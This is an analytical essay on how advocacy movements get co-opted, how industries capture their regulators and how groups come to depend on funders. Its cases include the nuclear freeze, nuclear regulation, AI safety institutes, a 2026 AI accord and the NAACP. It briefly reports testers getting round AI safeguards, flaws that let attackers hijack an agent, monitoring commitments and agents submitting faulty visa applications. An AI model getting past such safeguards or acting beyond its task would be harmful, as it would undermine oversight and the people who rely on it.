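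On 4 May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, after amending it so that the freeze would lapse if the two sides did not agree to reduce their arsenals within a set time. Supporters of new weapons could then vote for it as a statement in favour of negotiation. Less than three weeks later, the House voted by 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. At least 92 of the 278 members who had supported the freeze therefore did not vote against the missile. Some influential Democrats backed the MX in return for a promise that President Reagan would be more flexible in arms talks. The Senate rejected the freeze that October.

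Activists also turned to elections, setting up a political committee called Freeze Voter. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, endorsed the freeze, but Reagan won 49 states. The freeze campaign then shrank quickly, and in 1987 it merged with SANE, an older disarmament group.

By 1985, the freeze campaign closely fit Gamson's description of co-optation, because Congress and a major party had accepted it as a legitimate voice while both superpowers kept building weapons. But in December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. The world's stockpile has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. Whether the campaign looks co-opted or successful therefore depends on the period one considers and how much of the later change one credits to it.

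### Did the campaigns restrain governments?

Lawrence Wittner (2009), in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear*, argues that three waves of protest against nuclear weapons, in the late 1940s, around 1960 and in the early 1980s, each pushed governments towards restraint. In his view, the protests against nuclear testing largely produced the 1963 treaty that banned tests above ground, and the freeze campaign helped turn Reagan from an opponent of arms control into a champion of abolishing nuclear weapons.

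Much of this evidence rests on timing, and other events may explain the same changes. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 wanting arms cuts, and Wittner overstates Reagan's change of mind when he says that Reagan embraced SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range weapons. Reagan observed its limits for some years but abandoned them in 1986. Officials' statements about using nuclear weapons are better evidence, because officials have little reason to exaggerate how much the public constrains them. In 1956 Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., the American ambassador to the United Nations, complained that the bomb's "bad name" seriously inhibited his country from using it. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser for part of the Vietnam War, recalled that fear of the public's reaction had helped to rule out nuclear weapons there. Still, people could have learned to dread the bomb from Hiroshima, without any campaign.

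In *How to Save the World*, David Meyer agrees that the movements won something but focuses more on what happened to them afterwards. He argues that a movement grows when experts and politicians fall out and the losing side turns to the public for help, and declines when institutions appear able to manage the problem, whether or not they have solved it. An official who opens arms talks can tell campaigners that the government shares their aims, which makes a large demonstration seem less urgent. On this account, even a sincere government response makes it harder for organisers to keep people protesting.

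Meyer's own example is the 1963 test ban. The number of nuclear tests rose after the treaty because governments moved them underground, and he concludes that arms control has in some ways protected the arms race. But many people had joined the campaign because they feared radioactive fallout in their children's milk, and the treaty dealt with most of that problem. This removed the most popular reason for supporting the campaigners who wanted to end the arms race.

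The two accounts are compatible, and Meyer's explains more. If he is right, the decline of the freeze movement is weak evidence that anyone betrayed it, and a campaign can't expect to stay at full strength in case a government goes back on a concession. Neither the Federation of American Scientists nor SANE could draw a large crowd on its own, but both survived the quiet years and were there to help when protest returned.

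### The AI safety institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. Both institutes hired researchers who had worried about catastrophic risks from AI long before government leaders did, and relied on developers to voluntarily give them access to models for testing.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Many critics saw this as a retreat to please the new American administration, and they may have been partly right.

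The government dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name but kept most of the work that the AI safety community cared about. This reversed the usual pattern of co-optation, in which an institution adopts its critics' language without the substance. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, said that its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined. An institute that existed to reassure the public would probably not have published that finding. Researchers in AI ethics, whose concerns about bias had been part of the original remit, lost more than those worried mainly about catastrophe, who gave up little besides the name. The change was therefore a substantial loss for the community only if it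 is taken to include both groups.

The institutes never had the power to stop a release. The British institute can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but its access depends on the developer's consent. If it tests a model that later causes a disaster, the public may well hold it partly responsible. Its staff are civil servants, so they cannot campaign against government policy, a milder version of the constraint on scientists with security clearances.

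The American institute, which advocates had wanted as a check on developers, changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test for risks from cyber-attacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess rival countries' AI systems and help American companies compete by resisting what the administration regarded as burdensome foreign regulation of them.

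The centre's technical work remained useful. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is an advantage in Gamson's sense, but a company has commercial reasons to fix such a flaw quickly. A harder test would be whether a company acted on a finding that meant months of delay.

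Advocates in the United States gained trained staff and a channel to the developers, but gave up much of their say over the institute's purpose. They may not have had much choice, since the administration could have closed it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most capable models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the scheme seems to be a reaction to cybersecurity risks. If so, the administration, which had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name, adopted one of the field's practices because the models had become more capable.

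### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, amid growing calls for regulation, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised. They would monitor their models during training and use, partly to ensure the models did not hack into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor would check independently. A committee of independent directors would then review the audits and make sure the company fixed any problems.

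Safety advocates had asked for outside audits for years. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's own directors, who can overrule it. The advocates had also asked for laws, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing.

The advocates did not sign the accord, so it would be odd to say that they traded anything away. (Some executives who did sign had long warned about AI, but they signed as heads of companies.) If the audits turn out to be rigorous, the outcome will be closer to what Gamson called pre-emption, in which opponents grant some of a group's demands without recognising the group. If not, the companies will have adopted the language of safety while conceding very little. Either way, Meyer's argument suggests that a signed promise makes a campaign for legislation look less urgent to people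 who have not read the accord closely.

The administration's next steps went somewhat further than the accord. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", with 120 days to recommend what the government should do. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force was considering whether to make developers report incidents, and that its chair, Jay Clayton, said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. One of his deputies, Scott Kupor, wanted officials to be able to verify what companies claimed about safety. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor also opposed slowing development, on the grounds that other countries would carry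 on. The force might therefore give advocates of transparency much of what they want without giving anything to those who want a pause.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports criticism from two Democrats in Congress. Lori Trahan objected to the lack of a durable strategy with congressional authority, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether the force would produce real protections or only good publicity. Both have a partisan motive to criticise the president, but the point about durability is sound, because Trump or his successor could drop the accord without asking Congress.

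CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines, which officials set when they met the companies again on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it would "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make the promises easier to check, but a company can meet all of them without changing anything about a model. A company delaying a release after an auditor objected would be better evidence of substance, but outsiders would learn of this only if somebody published the auditor's findings.

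## Regulatory capture and warnings that benefit an industry

A company may welcome regulation that its competitors would find harder to follow. People who warn about a technology can therefore help firms that sell it, even if nobody has bribed or persuaded them.

### Why an industry might want rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can force people to comply, which no company can do. It could give an industry money, but a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter the market. When he wrote, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938.

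On his account, voters allow this because each of them loses too little to notice. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, but that was only about $25 each, too little to make studying the issue worthwhile. The oil companies gained enough to follow the issue closely and to give politicians the votes and money their parties needed.

Market concentration affects lobbying because each company is tempted to let the others pay for it. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to an industry and a campaign for it costs $5 million. A firm with a tenth of the market gains $10 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign. If a hundred equal firms share the market, each gains $1 million and none would pay for the campaign alone. ProMarket (2021) traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson. Stigler offered the link between concentration and lobbying only as a plausible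 conjecture.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were too long for trucks to compete, and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern suggests that economic interests shape rules, but those interests included farmers and road users. Stigler also compared when states began to license eleven occupations, but more than half of the effects he estimated were not statistically significant.

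Stigler's own data suggested that regulation can favour small companies. The government gave the smallest oil refineries import quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Sam Peltzman developed the theory further and made it less absolute. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts his point that a rule can improve safety and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford the trials that American regulators require far more easily than small ones can, but the trials also keep dangerous drugs off the market.

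### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in government, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why rules that benefit an industry also need sincere supporters. The title refers to American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. A politician could please both groups while appearing to act only for the public good.

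The two groups may want different details, however. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), noted that bootleggers would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they wanted less competition, not less alcohol. He cites the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power stations, even those that burned clean coal. This helped producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States by giving power companies less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. Most environmental groups celebrated too, although an emissions limit would have let each power station find the cheapest way to meet it.

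The Baptists in this story are not captured, because they would have campaigned for Sunday closing even without the bootleggers. An environmental group that supported scrubbers because it thought them easy to enforce helped the eastern coal producers without being captured by them. If the group had preferred an emissions limit and switched after the coal producers offered it an alliance, that would be evidence of capture. In either case, nobody could tell from the coal producers' profits whether the air was dirty.

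Profits are also poor evidence of who caused a rule. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. Timber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser, which owned forests, earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81 per cent on the previous year. The company had hired biologists to look for owls on other people's land, so it evidently saw the opportunity, but Yandle gives no evidence that it caused the closures.

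### Did American nuclear regulators favour the industry?

Critics of American nuclear regulation accuse it both of serving the industry and of overburdening it. The first charge goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage companies to build reactors and to regulate them. By the 1970s there was good evidence that the commission put promotion ahead of regulation. At hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, the Union of Concerned Scientists and its allies obtained documents in which the commission's own specialists doubted that the systems would work as claimed. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory until he lost the post in 1973, recalled Chet Holifield telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Holifield was a senior member of the congressional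 committee that oversaw the commission.

This was bias, but the industry was probably not its main cause. Congress had ordered the commission to promote reactors, and utilities were at first reluctant to build them. In 1957 Congress limited companies' liability for accidents partly to overcome that reluctance. The Carpenter and Moss standard requires the industry's own action and intent, and here the government was doing much of the pushing. (The American government's AI testing centre, which now also has to help American companies compete, has a milder version of the same conflict.)

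In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC no longer had to promote the industry, but it inherited the old commission's staff and rules, and was still accused of being too close to the industry. In 1987 a House subcommittee titled its report on the agency *NRC Coziness with Industry*. Critics also point out that the NRC gets most of its budget from fees that reactor owners pay, though the fees are compulsory, so an owner can't threaten to withhold them.

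The best-documented later case is the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC asked the owners of Davis-Besse and similar reactors to check for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a shutdown planned for the spring, and the NRC let it run the reactor until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense. This is close to the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for, since the company had pressed for the delay and gained from it. However, FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the reactor's condition, so part of the failure was deception. One bad decision also doesn't show that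 the agency repeatedly favoured the industry.

### Did fear of radiation make reactors expensive?

The opposite charge is that regulators absorbed an exaggerated fear of radiation and made companies pay for it. It begins with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer, $r$, is proportional to the dose, $d$, however small the dose is:

$$r = \beta d$$

In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies estimated that a dose of 10 rem would cause cancer in about one person in 100, which makes $\beta$ about 0.001 per rem. The average American receives about 0.62 rem a year, half from natural sources and half from medical imaging, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025). The annual limit for nuclear workers is 5 rem, which on this model adds a cancer risk of about 1 in 200, and the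 limit for members of the public is 0.1 rem, which adds a risk of 1 in 10,000.

Nobody can observe a risk as small as that. David Brenner, a radiation researcher, told Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that about 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway. Researchers would need to compare about 38,000 exposed people with 38,000 others to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of 10 rem. For 0.1 rem they would need about 380 million people in each group, more than the population of the United States.

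This weakens one common argument against the model. Reason cites a July 2025 review by Idaho National Laboratory, which concluded that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below 10 rem when people receive the dose slowly. But most studies would find nothing significant even if the model were right. The review's better argument is that cells repair some of the damage, which is a reason to expect less harm at low doses. However, David Richardson and colleagues, who followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, reported in 2023 that cancer deaths rose with dose, even among workers whose total dose was below about 10 rem. Smoking and other habits could explain some of that increase. The evidence does not settle whether a threshold exists, and it does not show that regulators invented the danger.

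Regulators also require companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the limits. In principle, a company stops when further protection costs more than it is worth. The NRC suggests a value of $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (a person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person). A shield that cost $100,000 and spared ten workers one rem each would cost $10,000 per person-rem, so the company could reasonably refuse to install it. With the cancer risk above, the NRC's figure is about $5 million for each cancer prevented, which is little evidence that the agency is overreacting.

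Companies often spend much more than the official value. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026, says the industry's own benchmarks generally exceed it by a wide margin. Companies may set them high because they fear inspectors, and the agency admits that the word "reasonable" was vague enough to allow inconsistent enforcement. They may also want to reassure their workers, or to do well when the industry's own safety body compares plants.

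According to the same document, all its proposed changes, including the end of ALARA, would together save the industry only about $9.5 million a year. If the whole sum went to America's roughly 95 reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, whereas a large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and designers of new reactors may gain more than owners of old ones, whose shielding is already in place. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA made nuclear power unaffordable. Rules meant to prevent meltdowns, such as those on containment buildings and emergency cooling, probably cost far more, and people can fear a meltdown without believing that tiny doses are harmful.

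Scientific advisory bodies adopted the linear no-threshold model, which did not originate with anti-nuclear campaigners. The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* lists several that still supported it in 2021, including the National Academies. Public alarm did have some effect. After two government scientists, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, claimed that permitted doses could kill thousands of Americans a year, the Atomic Energy Commission proposed in 1971 to limit reactors' routine releases to about 1 per cent of the existing limit. But many reactors already released little enough to meet the new figure.

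### The 2025 order and what followed

In an executive order of 23 May 2025, President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). According to the American Institute of Physics, he criticised the model in the order as lacking a "sound scientific basis". But the NRC kept the model, as it had in 2021 when it rejected three petitions against it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that little new evidence had appeared since then.

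In 2021 the NRC defended the ALARA duty as requiring only reasonable measures, but in July 2026 it gave way and proposed replacing the duty with a "graded approach", under which companies take more precautions as doses approach the limits. The annual limit for workers would remain 5 rem, but a worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total over five years stayed within 25. On the linear model, this would not raise a worker's maximum legal risk over five years, since 5 rem a year already adds up to 25. Losing ALARA could matter more, because it gave companies a reason to keep doses well below the limit.

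The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) says that the agency "bent to political pressure". This seems right about ALARA. The agency still describes the ALARA duty as it did in 2021, and says the order gave it a chance to correct problems in how inspectors and companies applied that duty. Trump had also dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, which must have made refusal look risky. But pressure from a president is industry capture only if the industry was behind it. The government's stated reason was the demand for electricity, partly from AI data centres.

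The NRC had not issued a final radiation rule by late November 2026, although the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA at its own sites. Other changes under the order were further along. In October the NRC made it easier for companies to reuse safety data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* names two reactor start-ups, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, among the supporters. Both had joined a lawsuit against the NRC in 2025, so in this case there is evidence of what companies wanted and did. On 3 November the NRC published strict deadlines for hearings at which opponents can contest a licence. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says that the NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers.

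Two weeks later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) narrowed the work of its independent committee on reactor safety. The committee would lose its power to recommend new rules and to receive an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the expected saving at about $390,000 a year. That is a small return for weakening an outside check while the agency is also losing experienced staff.

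### Do AI warnings protect incumbents?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said that the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. The investor Marc Andreessen had applied Yandle's model to AI in 2023, casting heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. (Both men have invested in technology start-ups, so they have interests of their own.)

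Regulation can favour an industry's largest companies. Paperwork that costs $2 million a year takes 0.4 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but 20 per cent if it earns $10 million. Officials may also rely on the largest companies for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this makes fast-moving technologies especially prone to capture, and that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may make matters worse.

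But AI companies did not invent the warnings. I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion fifty years before OpenAI existed, and advocacy groups, not developers, sponsored California's most ambitious AI safety bill in 2024. The technology industry's general record also counts against Sacks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It presents capture by teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose work AI threatens as at least as great a concern.

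Other critics accuse AI companies of weakening safety laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress to license the most powerful models. A month later TIME reported that the company had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, and ten described influence over academic research. The interviews show what a small group of informed people feared, but they don't measure how often capture happened.

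### Developers and California's bills

California offers better evidence, because companies had to take positions on specific bills. SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, would have required developers to adopt safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers.

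| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before the final votes |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step |

Google also opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, said that California should probably pass it.

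Three of the largest developers opposed SB 1047. If incumbents wanted safety laws to keep out start-ups, they should have favoured the bill, because few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model. Many start-ups and their investors also opposed it, fearing that it would discourage companies from releasing models they could build on. A simpler theory, that companies resist rules in proportion to the cost of complying, predicts these positions better. It also explains why opposition softened for SB 53, which required large developers to provide documents that several of them already published voluntarily.

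Anthropic is the main exception, and Yandle's model may fit it best. Before giving SB 1047 its lukewarm support, the company asked legislators to remove the state's power to punish inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, so the developer friendliest to the bill helped weaken it, although Anthropic argued that premature rules might lock in bad practices. SB 53 then required little change from Anthropic, which already had a published safety policy, and obliged its rivals to have one too. A company that sincerely wanted safer AI would also have supported the bill because it bound rivals.

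Sacks's accusation about start-ups doesn't fit SB 53 well, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point in reply. Sacks could answer that other states might set lower thresholds, but he would then need to show that Anthropic had asked for them. Anthropic does try to influence elections. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped launch a rival political fund with more than $100 million, which opposes strict state rules. Both sides are deliberately trying to influence policy, and the side opposing regulation has considerably more money.

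The advocates behind SB 1047 look more like "Baptists", who support regulation on principle, than captured groups, since they backed the bill against opposition from most of the industry. Critics did identify one possible "bootlegger", someone who stood to profit from the regulation. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety services. In July 2024 he announced that he would give up his stake, and he continued to support the bill.

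SB 813, introduced in 2025 and carried into 2026, gives developers more to gain. Under the original proposal, state-approved private bodies would certify AI models, and certified developers would have some legal protection against lawsuits over harm. Stigler would expect large developers to want this, because they could afford certification and smaller rivals might not. But companies that only wanted weaker rules would also like the protection, so their support would not show which theory is right. No leading developer seems to have campaigned publicly for the bill in its first year, which is mild evidence against both theories, though companies can also lobby privately or through trade associations. Their requests for amendments would be better evidence, especially if a company that praised certification in public had asked for the legal protection without the inspections.

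## Dependence on funders

Most advocacy groups cannot pay their staff without donors, and donors have aims of their own. Social scientists call this resource dependence, the exposure to outside influence that comes from needing another party's money, access, data or staff. Suppose a foundation would rather have reactors inspected than banned. It can limit its grants to groups that already want inspections, or offer a group that wants a ban a grant restricted to work on inspections. The group's director may guess what the foundation would like and stop calling for a ban before applying. Or the foundation may support the group for ten years without interfering and then stop, leaving the group unable to pay its staff.

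A tied grant, or a group's guess about what its donor wants, can lead to capture by changing what the group asks for. When donors choose which groups to fund, they change the field instead, because some groups grow while others close. A donor who leaves may have no agenda, but fear of losing donors is much of the reason groups are anxious to please them.

### Professional groups and protest groups

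In "Channeling Black Insurgency" (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied how donors chose among American civil rights groups. They used newspaper reports of protests and data on funding to examine whether outside money had started the movement and whether it had then co-opted or "channelled" it. According to the lecture slides *Organizational Issues* (2014), they found that people mobilised first and the outside money followed. Jenkins and Eckert also found that this money favoured professional groups, which relied on paid staff such as lawyers, over groups that organised marches and sit-ins.

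Channelling can happen without any group changing its plans. If a law office and a protest group each spend $1 million a year, and foundations give the law office another $2 million, protest falls from half of the movement's spending to a quarter. The protest group's budget is unchanged, but a young activist looking for a job will probably find one at the law office.

The timing suggests that wealthy donors didn't create the movement, but it doesn't show why they gave. Donors who wanted to calm the protesters and donors who had just noticed a good cause would both have arrived after the protests began. Herbert Haines argued that militant groups even increased donations to moderate ones. It is also unclear whether channelling weakened the movement. Lawyers could enforce the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 in ways that marchers could not, and people had less reason to march once those laws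 had passed.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis (2019) argues that a foundation redirected the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from fighting racist violence to fighting segregated schools. She calls this "movement capture", and thinks funders have most influence when an organisation has few other donors and is young or short of money.

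The American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, was an unlikely foundation to capture a group it funded. In 1920 Charles Garland, a Harvard student who objected to private property, refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to take it and give it to radical causes. The fund opened in 1922, and Garland told its directors not to use grants to control anybody's policy. One of its first grants was $2,500 for the NAACP's campaign for a federal law against lynching.

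Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940, eleven sets a year, to find out what its priorities were. She counted mentions of labour, education, voting and criminal justice, which included lynching and mob violence. She used keywords but read each passage to exclude false matches, such as "union" meaning marriage rather than a labour union. Racial violence was the most mentioned issue every year from 1911 to 1931. After that, education rose sharply and came to dominate the agenda.

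Francis traces the change to May 1929, when the Fund stopped accepting applications and decided to consider only projects that its own directors or committees sponsored. One committee then designed a legal campaign for the NAACP, but the campaign shrank as the Depression cut the value of the Fund's investments.

| Date | Money | What the campaign would cover |
|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | About $300,000 proposed | Schools, voting, railways and juries, with $10,000 for work on lynching |
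| May 1930 | $100,000 approved | Schools, railway cars, juries and residential segregation |
| 1933 | $20,000 requested, $10,000 approved | Schools and interstate transport |
| 1934 | The same $10,000 | Schools only |

The NAACP badly needed the Garland Fund's money. Before the Fund, no foundation had supported it and nobody had given it $1,000 or more. In March 1930 Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, complained that Walter White, the NAACP's acting head, was slow to send cost estimates. A colleague advised White to find out what Ernst had in mind. White asked Ernst to "tell me specifically what you want", and two weeks later sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested, adding that he had "no pride of authorship".

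The letters are good evidence that White deferred to Ernst, but weaker evidence that Ernst made him give up anti-lynching work for work on schools. The passages Francis quotes are about costs and legal plans and do not mention that choice. The plan the Fund approved two months later still covered four subjects. Francis reads White's slowness as quiet resistance, which is possible, but White also said that the NAACP had already supplied the figures.

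### Whose idea was the schools campaign?

John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, has disputed Francis's account. In a debate with her, he argued that the NAACP's leaders had co-opted the Fund and used its money for an agenda they already had (summarised in Dan Ernst, 2020, *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*).

James Weldon Johnson was well placed to do this. He ran the NAACP during the 1920s (Witt, 2020), was one of the Fund's directors, and sat on the committee of three that designed the campaign. The 1929 rule, which Francis sees as when the funder took over the agenda, therefore gave the NAACP's leader a direct route to the money. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, adds that these committees had almost complete control over grants in their fields, and that more and more of the money went to insiders' projects.

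The directors also had to be persuaded, because they mainly wanted to strengthen trade unions. According to *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022), some worried that the NAACP had no labour programme. Johnson and White replied that unions could not succeed while racism divided the workforce. In a passage from Witt's book quoted in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (Adams, 2025), they said that Black workers did not dare to organise, and that the lawsuits would create an atmosphere "favorable to bold, aggressive action". The directors approved the grant by six votes to five, and Baldwin opposed it. If the Fund had been imposing its own preferences, one would expect a labour programme and a less divided board.

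Francis answers that education was the Fund's other favourite subject, but its directors often used "education" to mean political persuasion. The 1924 programme she quotes called for "consistent propaganda", and the Fund recorded its grant for the NAACP's advertisements against lynching as support for an "educational campaign". By Witt's count, more than a quarter of its grants went to publications and a fifth to workers' education. These figures show little sign of a special interest in the public schools of the South. The first grant concerning those schools came about because W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, applied for money to study them. Witt's *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025) says that the early grants to Du Bois and Johnson for such studies stressed the value of education for organising.

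Some of Witt's evidence is weak too. Anyone asking a labour-minded foundation for money had good reason to describe the project as help for labour, so Johnson and White's pitch is a poor guide to what they would have done with an unconditional grant. A report Johnson wrote for the Fund in 1924 is better evidence, since no large grant was on offer at the time. Of its five recommendations, continued work against lynching came first and equal funding for Black schools came last.

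The board minutes do not settle the question, because they measure attention, and a new set of lawsuits gives a board more to discuss even if nobody has cut the work on lynching. The NAACP's accounts would be more useful, since they could show whether it moved its own unrestricted income away from lynching after 1930. Francis accepts that it kept campaigning for a federal law against lynching, though she thinks the education cases tied up most of its resources. Cooper's *Learning to Lobby* describes how the NAACP became better at that campaign during the 1930s and worked on it with President Roosevelt. Lynching had also become less common. The Tuskegee Institute, which kept the standard count, recorded 83 lynchings in 1919 and 10 in 1929. This decline might explain a gradual loss of attention, but not a sharp change after 1931.

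The NAACP's persistence after the money ran out favours Witt's account. It received only about $30,000 in total, yet it continued the school cases until it won *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. It had trained lawyers for this work by the time the money ran out, so habit may explain some of its persistence, but probably not twenty years of it. The call for a "first offensive" against unequal school funding also comes from a June 1930 document that Francis attributes to Johnson in the notes.

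The Fund clearly influenced the NAACP's priorities, and the power was very unequal. The lawsuits used 3 per cent of everything the Fund spent, while the grant was the largest the NAACP had ever received. But capture requires that the funder diverted the group from its purpose. Equal schooling was part of the NAACP's purpose, and one of its leaders helped to make the decision on both sides. Witt now calls the story "neither capture nor cooptation, but instead mutual remaking", which is hard to dispute, since any two organisations that work together for years will change each other. Bhargava (2026), in *A Lightning Strike of a Lineage*, thinks that each side captured the other to some extent. (He runs a foundation and has written an article with Francis.)

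### Think tanks and nuclear weapons

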